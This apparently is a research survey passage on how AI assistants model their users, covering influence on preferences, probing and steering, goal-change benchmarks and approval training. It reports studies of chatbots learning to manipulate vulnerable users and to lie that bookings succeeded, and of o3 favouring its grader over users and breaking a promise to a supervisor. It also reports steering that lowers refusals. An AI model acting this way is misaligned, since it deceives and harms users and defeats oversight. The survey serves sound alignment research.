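| Criterion | Whose judgement counts | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | Influence him (100 against 30) | Rewards making people easier to please |
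| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Influence him (300 against 30) | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Do nothing (30 against −300) | Can lock in his first preferences |
| Natural shifts | Bob's as it would have developed without the AI | Do nothing | Gives up on helping him develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, but the AI may not alter how he changes | Do nothing | Often permits little else |
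| Myopic reward | Bob's at the present step only | Do nothing (10 against −100) | Limits ability and can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of Bob's | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version's, and none may prefer inaction | Do nothing | Often permits only inaction |

Doing nothing looks right for Bob, but Carroll and colleagues then tell a different story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudges when she is tired but is glad of them once she has energy. Many people would want the AI to nudge her. Any criterion that uses only the numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike, so the mathematical structure may not be enough to determine which influence is acceptable.

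An AI that sticks to a person's original wishes can also influence them. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is now unhappy at every step.

If the agent can influence the person, tracking error therefore has no single meaning until someone chooses a criterion, and that choice affects what the agent must contain. An assistant that follows the woman's original wishes needs only a record of them. To follow what she would have wanted without the assistant, it needs a causal model, because it never observes that version of her. Even a comparison with inaction is unclear once the assistant has been filtering her listings for a month, because doing nothing could mean showing her every listing or none.

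Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the AI knows how the person's preferences change. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing between criteria remains difficult even with perfect knowledge. Their deliberately small examples show that each criterion can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users.

### Whether a perfect tracker would listen

The theorem's ideal controller uses outside information until it reaches its target, then runs without it. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* shows how ignoring observations can be consistent with Bayesian reasoning. In the earlier example of an agent chasing a target round a ring of squares, suppose the target is permanently red or permanently blue. When the agent is on square 5, its equivalent reasoner believes that the target is on square 5 and either red or blue. Even if the reasoner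 sees that the target is red, it next believes only that the target is on square 6 and either red or blue. In the reasoner's simplified picture of the world, any colour can follow any other, so seeing red rules out neither colour at the next step.

An assistant like this would already have made every change that its copy of the woman predicted. Her messages would matter only when the copy was wrong, which is when corrigibility matters most. If she went on a date in week four and decided to stay in the neighbourhood for reasons missing from the copy, an assistant that had stopped listening to her would carry on across town with complete confidence.

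The reply is that an unforeseen change makes the error nonzero, which restarts feedback. This is a good reply for an ordinary error-driven controller, because it never disconnects its sensor.

However, restarting the feedback doesn't immediately undo the old prediction. Suppose the woman's rent ceiling has been rising by £10 a week, and at £1,200 she says that she will go no higher. The drift-learning agent is exactly on target, while the simple agent is £20 behind:

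| Weeks after she stops | Simple agent's filter | Drift-learning agent's filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1,180 | £1,200 |
| 1 | £1,190 | £1,210 |
| 2 | £1,195 | £1,215 |
| 3 | £1,197.50 | £1,216.50 |

The agent with the better model spends the next three weeks moving further above her limit. It eventually comes back down, but an assistant could have paid a deposit by then. A designer could prevent this by resetting the drift state to zero whenever she makes an explicit correction. The assistant would then have to recognise her message as a correction and treat it differently from an ordinary error reading.

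Feedback also resumes only when the agent measures an error. If she tells the assistant to abandon the search, the rent error may stay at zero because the rent filter still matches her ceiling. An agent that responds only to that error will keep searching. It needs a separate way to receive the order to stop, such as the module that Carey proposes. An agent that influences her can also bring its error back to zero by changing her mind.

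The worry that an assistant will stop listening to its principal is less serious in practice if she keeps changing her mind in small, unpredictable ways. The assistant then needs her messages to stay close to her goals, so it can never safely ignore them. The risk is greater if developers train or test an assistant on simulated users who follow a fixed script, because an assistant that has memorised the script could score the same as one that still checks each message. To tell them apart, the developers would have to include users who depart from the script, and some who tell the assistant to stop.

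## Whether language models hold a model of their user

Two assistants can behave alike for different reasons, so researchers also look inside the network. A language model's *user model* is whatever it internally represents about the person it is talking to. Evidence for user models comes mainly from two techniques, probing and steering. Most of it concerns traits such as age and gender, although some recent experiments look for what a user wants.

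### Probing and steering

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts some property from these numbers. To look for the wish for a spare room, a researcher could record the activations $x$ at the end of many conversations, some with people who want one and some with people who don't. The researcher would then fit one weight per number, so that

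$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

comes out near 1 for people who want the room and near 0 for the others. Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The last step is to test the probe on new conversations.

A high score shows that the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract. The network may still make no use of it. *Steering* tests for use by adding a multiple of some direction $v$ to the activations while the model writes its answer:

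$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

If steering the network towards "wants a spare room" makes an assistant list more two-bedroom flats, that direction affects behaviour. But a hard enough push in almost any direction changes something, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of an equally large push in a random direction. Steering also shows only what the network does when somebody interferes with it. A user model in the stronger sense must guide what the assistant does and change when the user changes, and neither technique alone establishes this.

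### Fixed traits and the wording objection

Much of the later work builds on *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They then trained two kinds of probe to predict these attributes from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. *Reading probes* used the activations at the end of an unfinished sentence added to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is". *Control probes* used the activations at the end of the user's last message. The reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

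To test steering, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each trait and generated two answers to each, steering towards opposite kinds of user, such as an adolescent and an older adult. GPT-4 then matched the answers to the users, and was right in 93% to 100% of cases when the steering directions came from control probes, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the changes were harmful. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights, but when the researchers steered it towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

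Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asked how well one could do on the same conversations without any language model. Garg trained a simple classifier on counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters:

| Accuracy | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest group | 25% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Reading probe | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
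| Control probe | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Wording alone | 98% | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| Wording of the user's turns alone | 98% | 91% | 98% | 95% |
| Wording, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's | 88% | 76% | – | 90% |

Every reading probe scores within the margin of error of the word counts, and every control probe scores below them. In the last row, the word counts did worse on another program's writing, which suggests that some of the cues were habits of the program that wrote the conversations.

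A chatbot can learn about a user here only from the text, so depending on words is not in itself a fault. But counting words already gives the right answer so often that a probe could improve on it by at most eight percentage points, and only such an improvement would show that the network had worked anything out. Probes were generally more accurate in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues took as evidence that they weren't simply picking up the raw text, but even there they did no better than counting words.

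Garg concludes that these accuracies show neither that the language model has a model of its user nor that it lacks one. Testing for one would require data in which the wording doesn't reveal the trait. Another of Garg's reanalyses shows what a positive result could look like. Earlier researchers had trained probes to detect truth in statements comparing numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish translations. The probes reached 97% accuracy on the translations, while a classifier trained in the same way on word counts fell to 49%, about what guessing gives.

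This objection doesn't affect the steering results, since Garg examined only the probes. Steering Llama-2-Chat along certain directions does change its answers as if the user were older or poorer. However, a direction learned from role-played conversations may mix a trait with the vocabulary that goes with it. If steering towards "adolescent" made the chatbot use more slang, GPT-4 could match the answer to the adolescent by its slang.

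Even a perfect representation of a user's age or gender would not be one of the three kinds of model distinguished earlier. The woman's age and gender stay the same throughout her six-week flat search, while her goals change twice. These traits could help an assistant guess her first goals, but they aren't a record of what she wants and can't explain why she changes her mind in the third week.

### Using the model's own answers

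In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model's own answers as labels instead of scripted traits. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using about 27,000 real chatbot conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts. After each one, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes. Five were demographic, such as gender and income, and the other eight included emotional state, trust in AI and whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. Holmov and colleagues call the probabilities of the answers the model's *beliefs*, which can be wrong about the user.

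They then trained a small add-on to carry the beliefs from one copy of the network to another:

1. One copy processes the conversation. A matrix $A$ compresses its activations $h_1$ from 4,096 numbers to 128: $v = A h_1$.
2. Another copy gets only a question, such as "Which best describes this user's intent?", and never sees the conversation.
3. A matrix $B$ adds the 128 numbers to that copy's activations: $h_2' = h_2 + Bv$.
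4. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, until the copy that never saw the conversation gives each answer with nearly the same probability as the language model that did.

All the information about the user has to pass through those 128 numbers, so the researchers can read them with probes or edit them to steer the network. For instance, they steered it from "male" to "female" by taking the average difference in $v$ between conversations with those two answers and adding it through $B$.

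| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score from all activations | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Probe score from the 128 numbers | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Probe score from random numbers | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Answers changed by steering with all activations | 21% | 38% | 21% |
| Answers changed by steering with the 128 numbers | 78% | 51% | 44% |
| Answers changed by a random push | 13% | 27% | 15% |

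(The probe score gives every possible answer equal weight, and a perfect probe would score 1.) The 128 numbers keep nearly all the information a probe can read, and steering with them works far better than steering with the full activations. Some of that advantage comes from training $B$ to change answers to these same questions. The edits were also imprecise. In Llama, steering one attribute changed 37% of the answers about the other twelve.

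A test on harmful requests is more informative, because the add-on had no training in refusing them. Llama refused 98% of the requests without steering and 62% when steered towards "benign user". Steering it in a random direction or from "female" to "male" lowered refusals to 87% in each case. So about 11 points of the 36-point drop could come from disturbing the network at all, and the remaining 25 are specific to the "benign user" direction.

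It's less clear that the direction represents the user's intent. Holmov and colleagues found that it is nearly the same as the directions for a trusting user, a conversational style and tolerance of AI errors. Since many of the training texts were adversarial prompts, the direction might also partly encode how dangerous the *request* looks. Pushing the model along it would then make the request seem safer, whoever sent it.

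The method partly avoids the wording objection, because nobody wrote the real conversations to display a trait, and the labels are the language model's answers instead of a scriptwriter's instructions. Holmov and colleagues also built 15,000 prompts that open with a plain statement about the user, such as "I don't have much money", followed by an unrelated task. Probes trained on those statements scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar ones but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.52 to 0.72 on the plain statements, which suggests that they had learned more than the phrasing of one dataset.

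However, the only lower baseline for the probes is random numbers. The language model's answers depend on the text, so a classifier that only counts words might predict them too, but Holmov and colleagues don't report how well one would do. Adversarial prompts in particular may have a distinctive vocabulary. The steering results are therefore better evidence than the probe scores. They show that a compact internal state affects both the model's answers about its user and how it treats a request, even if that state is partly a summary of how the user writes.

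These models are small and open. Evidence about the largest models is mostly behavioural, because few outsiders can see their activations. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can treat a recognised AI researcher differently from other users. With such a researcher, the models may report lower confidence about their own behaviour and be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. Such a model must distinguish these users internally, but the mechanism could be as simple as a response to a familiar e-mail address. A user's identity, like her age, is also a trait rather than a goal.

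### When a readable direction does little

A direction that is good for reading a property may be poor for changing it. Suppose older and younger users differ on two uncorrelated internal features:

| Feature | Difference between the groups' averages | Standard deviation within each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

A probe should give more weight to feature 2, which separates the groups more cleanly. The best linear probe divides the difference between the group averages on each feature by that feature's variance, so the weights are $2/4 = 0.5$ for feature 1 and $1/0.25 = 4$ for feature 2. But the average older user differs from the average younger one twice as much in feature 1 as in feature 2. Steering along the probe's direction changes feature 2 eight times as much as feature 1, which produces a combination that few real users would.

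Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the same directions work best for probing and steering in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a range of directions, from one like the probe's to the plain difference between averages. They compared steering at strengths that had equal side effects on unrelated text, so that no direction would score higher just by disturbing the network more. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between averages than the best direction for probing was.

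The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so the result may not apply to user traits, but the studies of users found a similar difference between reading a trait and steering with it. Chen and colleagues' control probes were less accurate than their reading probes but steered better. Holmov and colleagues' 128 numbers had slightly lower probe scores than the full activations, but steering with them changed up to four times as many answers. A developer could therefore give users a display that correctly shows what a chatbot has inferred about them and a slider that changes something other than that inference.

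Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, studied a language model fine-tuned to predict a person's film ratings from a written profile of their tastes. The model's internal representations of the profiles formed neat groups that followed the profiles' wording. The groups looked like types of viewer, but when the researchers labelled 1,500 people by the genre they had actually reviewed most, the groups matched those labels no better than chance. A probe for favourite genre was right 45% of the time, while always guessing romance would have been right 53% of the time. Steering changed the probe's reading but had almost no effect on the model's recommendations.

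Mamie and van den Bergh then pushed the activations from "romance" towards "crime". The probe's estimate of the probability that the user liked crime films rose from 6% to 100%. But the average predicted rating for crime films fell slightly, from 3.999 to 3.984, and the films moved by no more than 0.2 places on average in a list of 330. The researchers note that the probe's reversal was partly guaranteed, because they pushed the activations along the same difference that the probe measures.

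They attribute this to the training objective. The recommender learned to predict ratings of films that people had already chosen, and it mostly used the profile to judge whether someone gives high or low marks in general. It ranked a film the person had chosen at the 51st percentile among films they hadn't, which is about chance. A simpler system trained to rank films put it at the 81st. This result from one recommender doesn't show that chatbots also fail to use their user models, and the refusal experiment suggests that some do use them. But it does show that researchers have to measure the behaviour they care about, because steering may change a probe's reading without changing anything else.

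### What the user wants now

A few experiments test for something closer to a goal. Someone who asks "Did I do something wrong?" may want an honest opinion or comfort. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, had language models score prompts from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions about the user, including whether the user was seeking validation, emotional support or information. They then trained probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models. On average, the probes accounted for 64% of the variation in the scores in the 70-billion-parameter model and 50% in the 8-billion-parameter one.

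When Cheng and colleagues steered the models towards "seeking emotional support" and similar assumptions about the user, the models flattered and reassured users more. Steering towards "seeking information" reduced this behaviour. Unexpectedly, steering towards "seeking objectivity" made the answers vaguer.

Probes trained only on requests for personal advice did almost as well on other kinds of prompt, which is evidence that they don't just rely on one dataset's vocabulary. But Cheng and colleagues warn that their directions may capture features of the language that correlate with an assumption rather than the assumption itself, and that they haven't shown that each assumption has a unique internal state.

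The assumptions can also be wrong. Survey participants judged the aim of questions worded to invite reassurance. They chose emotional support or encouragement 94% of the time when the question was addressed to another person, but 58% of the time when they imagined asking an AI. The language models gave such questions high scores for validation-seeking, as if the user were talking to a friend.

This is evidence that the model records the user's current goal, or at least what she wants from the next reply. The model infers this, since she hasn't said which kind of answer she wants. The scores describe the present, so they aren't a forecast.

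### After the user changes her mind

The flat search is a harder test when the woman replaces one stated goal with another. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied such updates in eight language models, using dialogues about tasks such as bookings. From the activations just before a model acted, probes could tell fairly well which kinds of requirement were in force, but they recovered the exact values much better from the activations at the words where the user had stated them. In the flat search, this would mean that probes could detect a rent ceiling just before the model acts, but could recover the figure most easily from the activations at the words where she gave it.

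After an update, probes can still recover both figures at the places where she mentioned them. Choosing between the old and new values, they identified the old one at its original mention 87% to 90% of the time and the new one at its mention 89% to 94% of the time. But at the point of action, probes identified the current value only 48% to 59% of the time, when guessing gives 50%. Some of these tests used matched dialogues that contained the same two values and differed only in a final cue, so counting mentions of each value couldn't solve them.

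The models may still have the information that the probes failed to find. Llama-70B chose the right value in both dialogues of a matched pair 72% of the time, compared with 3% for Qwen-7B. On the items that the probes got wrong, three of the larger models chose correctly 76% to 82% of the time. These models must compute the current value somehow, but no simple probe found it stored in one place.

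Dokme and Heck also blocked the model's access to the message with the original value. This weakened the model's preference for that value by 14.7 log-probability units on average while the value was current, and by 6.3 after the user had replaced it, so the outdated instruction still had some influence. Right after an update, all eight models depended more on the new message than on the old one. Four turns later, four of them depended more on the old message, and the other four showed no clear difference.

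So these language models keep the whole conversation and work out which goal applies when they act, rather than keeping a note of the current goal and overwriting it. They sometimes get this wrong. An assistant like this might go back to searching at £1,200 several messages after the woman had raised her limit to £1,300. It could fail to take correction in this way without any motive to resist. Dokme and Heck reduced such errors with a small controller that uses the readable information to edit the model's database queries. The share of exactly correct queries rose from 32% to 62% across five models.

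Representations of traits can change quickly too. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a forum post, describes probes for the user's age in Llama-3.2-3B. When a new user took over mid-conversation, the probes' readings changed at once if the text stated the change, and within one or two turns if it didn't. But the model rarely mentioned the change or acted on it. A user model that tracks a change of user won't necessarily track a change in one user's goals, because a new goal may alter only one word, whereas a new user may alter the whole style of the conversation.

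Probes may also become unreliable over long conversations. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes directions for factuality along which a model represented information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. Steering along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. If representations of users behave similarly, a probe that researchers have checked on ten-turn chats could be misleading by the fifth week of a flat search, and a change in its reading might come from a change in how the model represents the user rather than a change in the user.

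### Forecasts and influence

The strongest claims would concern how a person's mind is changing and why. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B to track, turn by turn, whether someone was being persuaded. In one conversation between two people about giving to charity, the probe's estimate fell sharply when the listener refused, then rose again when the conversation closed with "Have a nice day!" The probe had misclassified politeness as agreement. Llama was also processing a transcript of a conversation between other people, so the result concerns what it can represent about a person, not how it treats its own user.

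*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) uses similar probes as a training signal. The estimates for conversations that ended in acceptance diverged from the rest within two or three turns. This early difference could support a forecast of the outcome, but it could equally reflect how receptive the listener already was, which would also predict acceptance. Training raised the probed persuasion scores well above those of an untrained persuader. This shows that a readable estimate of someone's state can become a target for influence without the persuader needing to represent why people give in.

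Engineers can also build in the strongest kind of model. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) describes a dialogue system with an explicit rule for how its actions change the user's hidden state, and another for how that state shows in the user's words. The first rule has the form of a causal model of the user, whether or not it is accurate. Because the rule is built in, it is not evidence of whether an ordinary language model learns such a rule unaided.

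None of these experiments isolates a forecast of what a user will want later. Conversations that meet Garg's condition could be used to test for one. Suppose each user is looking for a flat and has an ill mother, a brother and a sister. One sibling has offered to take the mother in, and one is about to move abroad. The user will need a spare room only if the same sibling is doing both. If all four combinations are equally common, "my brother has offered" and "my sister is moving" each appear just as often among users who will need the room as among those who won't, so simple word counts can't separate the two groups. A probe that could separate them before anyone mentioned a spare room would have found information about a future goal.

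Researchers would then have to steer the network along that direction and see whether the assistant started collecting two-bedroom flats. To look for a causal model, they could tell the assistant that it would send thirty listings a day instead of three, and check whether the network's internal forecast of the user's wishes changed the way real users' wishes do when they receive more listings.

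## Whether models trained to satisfy people learn to predict them

An assistant that could forecast its user's goals would sometimes act on a goal before the user stated it, and anyone could notice this without looking inside the network. Researchers study such behaviour mainly by changing a simulated user's goal partway through a task and measuring how well a language model adapts, or by training a model to win approval and examining what it learns about whoever gives that approval.

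### Goals that change partway through

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) contains 315 customer-service tasks in banking, retail and air travel. A language model plays the customer and works through a fixed list of goals, such as proving her identity, reviewing her transactions and then disputing one. She moves to the next goal after four turns on the same one, after a helpful answer, or when the assistant asks whether there is anything else. The assistant never sees the list, but the customer often announces the change.

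A change counts as *recovered* if the assistant acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human. Task success is scored separately, with 45% of the marks for taking the right actions, 30% for following the rules and 25% for communication. Rana and colleagues also counted redundant tool calls, mostly repeats of a database request the assistant had just made.

| | Changes recovered | Task success | Redundant tool calls |
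|---|---|---|---|
| Airline: GPT-4o | 92.2% | 59.5% | 13.5% |
| Airline: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2% | 69.9% | 24.1% |
| Airline: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6% | 40.0% | 14.5% |
| Retail: GPT-4o | 88.0% | 50.7% | 89.1% |
| Retail: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.5% | 79.6% | 65.4% |
| Retail: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.5% | 51.3% | 66.5% |

Gemini often kept following the old plan for several turns after the customer had dropped it. GPT-4o nearly always acknowledged the change, but on retail tasks it kept looking up the same things and asking the customer to confirm, which crowded out the information she needed. So an assistant can notice that a goal has changed and still serve the new one badly. These models are now well out of date, and the scores are better evidence of the kinds of failure than of how often current assistants fail.

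The benchmark also does little to reward foresight. A customer reviewing her transactions may well be about to dispute one, so an assistant could learn to prepare for that. But Rana and colleagues start timing when the customer states the new goal. If the assistant had already looked up the disputed payment and didn't repeat the lookup, their timing measure would count it as never having made a relevant tool call.

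### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Language models can lose track of a goal even when it never changes. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared 15 models on six kinds of task. The simulated user either gave complete instructions at once or revealed them over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces, mostly because the models became less reliable. After a model made a mistake, it tended not to recover. A woman who mentioned her maximum rent on Monday, her commute on Tuesday and the spare room on Wednesday might therefore get worse results than if she had sent it all in one message.

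Later papers disagree about why LLMs perform worse in multi-turn conversations. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and its method for closing that gap recovers much of the lost performance. This would suggest that an assistant needs a better model of its user.

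In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained one copy of a language model, which received a task's information over several turns, to match the answers of another copy that received it all in a single message. This greatly improved the multi-turn performance of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, raising it to 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Both copies received the same information, so most of the original drop must have come from failing to use what the user had said. A good record of the user's words would be enough for tasks like these, in which the user eventually says everything that matters. Chen and colleagues note that even the largest models still do worse when the information is spread over several turns.

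### Preferences that drift over months

*Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced PersonaMem, a benchmark that is closer to the flat search. It has about 6,000 questions and more than 180 conversation histories for 20 invented people, whose preferences change as things happen to them. According to *PersonaVLM* (2026), some questions ask the assistant to acknowledge a person's latest preference, some to trace how it has changed, and some to revisit the reasons for a change.

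An assistant needs only a record of the current goal to acknowledge the latest preference. The other questions require a longer record, but if the person has already explained why she changed her mind, the assistant can look up the explanation. None of these questions is about what she will want next. PersonaMem would be easy to adapt to test that, because the people in it change in response to events. Researchers could cut off a history just after an event, before the person mentions any new preference, and ask the assistant for a recommendation.

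*PersonaMem-v2* (2025) has over 1,000 personas and 26,000 preferences, many of them implied by ordinary requests rather than stated. Some preferences fit a stereotype of the person and others go against it. An assistant that guessed preferences from a user's age or job would get many of the stereotypical ones right and the rest wrong, so the benchmark can help distinguish a model of a particular user from a model of people like her.

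To test whether a user model improves performance, researchers need to give one to some assistants and not to others. *AI PERSONA* (2024) does this with 200 invented profiles. One assistant sees no profile, another sees the true profile, and a third can only retrieve similar past conversations. The difference in performance between the first two measures the value of a perfect record of the user. In related work, Dokme and Heck's small controller nearly doubled the share of exactly correct database queries by helping models use the current requirements.

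Both comparisons concern records. Testing forecasting would require another assistant with the same record plus a prediction of how the user's goals were about to change. If it did no better than the assistant with the record alone, that would support the view that reading the current instruction is enough.

### Learning who will approve

Benchmarks test models after training, so they can't show whether the training rewarded predicting people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the training itself. They trained Llama-3-8B with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Other language models played the users and rated the answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. After training on these ratings, the researchers collected new conversations and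 repeated the process.

When every simulated user could be won over by harmful answers, the chatbot learned to give such answers. It encouraged drug use in therapy-like conversations and agreed with extreme political opinions. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, it left out the risks, and more users went ahead.

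Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. Each conversation came with background text suggesting that the user was either gullible and dependent or able to make independent decisions. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the text gave some other cue instead of calling users gullible.

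A small calculation shows why such a rare group can matter. Suppose users give a thumbs up at these rates:

| Chatbot's policy | Vulnerable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives good advice | 20% | 80% | 78.8% |
| Always encourages the user | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

Targeting the vulnerable users raises the average by only 1.4 percentage points, but no other policy does as well. If paid annotators with the same tastes rate the answers instead, and the chatbot knows nothing about who they are, its best policy is to give everyone good advice because it has no cue to act on. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that a model can learn tricks that work on real annotators on average, but can't exploit one annotator's weaknesses without evidence of who is judging.

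Training on approval can thus select for some model of the person who approves. In this experiment, that model could be very simple, because the chatbot only had to tell one type of user from another. The chatbot also led some users to go ahead with something harmful. But it could have learned to leave out the risks without representing why this worked, because the training procedure sampled many answers and reinforced the ones that earned approval.

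The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and all the users were simulated. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but the training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harm, so they could not tell whether a chatbot would learn to plan a user's change of mind over a longer period.

The behaviour was hard to remove. Adding safety data to the training mix made little difference, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the total. When the researchers used another language model to filter out harmful conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity often barely changed.

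### When the grader and the user disagree

In those experiments the user was also the *grader*, the source of the score that training tries to raise. In much reinforcement learning, the grader is instead a program that runs tests on code or checks an answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can happen when the grader is not the user. A user asks for an odd number, but attached data indicate that the grader rewards even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 ignores the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

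Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the user wants, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that serves the user. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed:

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite.
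2. Train one copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare the styles they use.

The documents have to describe a conflict because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned only that EU law favoured a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it adopted the style. A model that cared only about users might likewise assume they want whatever the grader rewards.

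The team applied the method to four versions of o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers and EU law. When the documents set users against developers, the results changed comparatively little between versions, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any new information. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems but small and uncertain on some other tests.

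Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish the job without the tool. In each condition, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
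|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the grader rewarded honesty, the late version's honesty depended mostly on its prediction of what would score well. Someone who saw only those results would think it was the more trustworthy version.

These results show that o3 came to act more on beliefs about its grader, but not that it had learned to predict the grader unaided, because the researchers supplied the beliefs. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments where cheating is easier. This distinction grew during training, along with unspoken reasoning about graders. When Anthropic steered the model against its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This is good evidence that the model uses the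 representation, as the stronger notion of a model requires, but the representation is of the grader.

It is unclear how general the o3 result is. A forum user tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model could mean only that the documents didn't work, since they had to revise their own many times. But their evidence of an increase during ordinary training comes from a single run. They found a further sign of the effect in a version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to cheat on coding tests when Redwood Research trained it. On one style choice, that version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

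### Why training might favour predicting the grader

A model can earn a high score without representing its grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a program that scored highly in a boat-racing game by spinning in circles, with no concept of what was rewarding it. Meinke contrasts this with a model that could fake its test results but does the work properly, as its developers intended, because it predicts that a grader would probably catch it. We therefore can't tell from a high score whether a model predicts its grader, and we need some other reason to expect training to produce such predictions.

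Varied training may be one reason models learn to seek reward. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to work out when training favours reward-seeking, and proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes this more likely.

A simpler calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each environment has its own trick, which starts out 1,000 times as common as the strategy of working out what the grader wants. Both strategies succeed there, and each round of training doubles the weight of whatever succeeded. The 20 rounds are divided equally among the environments.

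| Number of environments | Doublings for each trick | Doublings for predicting the grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | The trick is still 1,000 times as common |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | They are about equally common |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | Predicting the grader is 262 times as common |

This assumes that a model that learns to predict the grader in one environment predicts it equally well in all the others. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can likewise start out rarer and still dominate if training is varied enough. Real training may not behave like either model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments.

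Varied training alone should favour predicting the user as much as predicting the grader, since both are general strategies. Predicting the grader scores higher only where the grader and the user disagree. If a grader scored flat-hunting assistants by the number of viewings they booked, an assistant that predicted the grader would send a user to ten poor flats, while one that predicted the user would send her to two good ones and score lower. Varied training with many slightly wrong graders could therefore produce assistants that are better at predicting graders than users.

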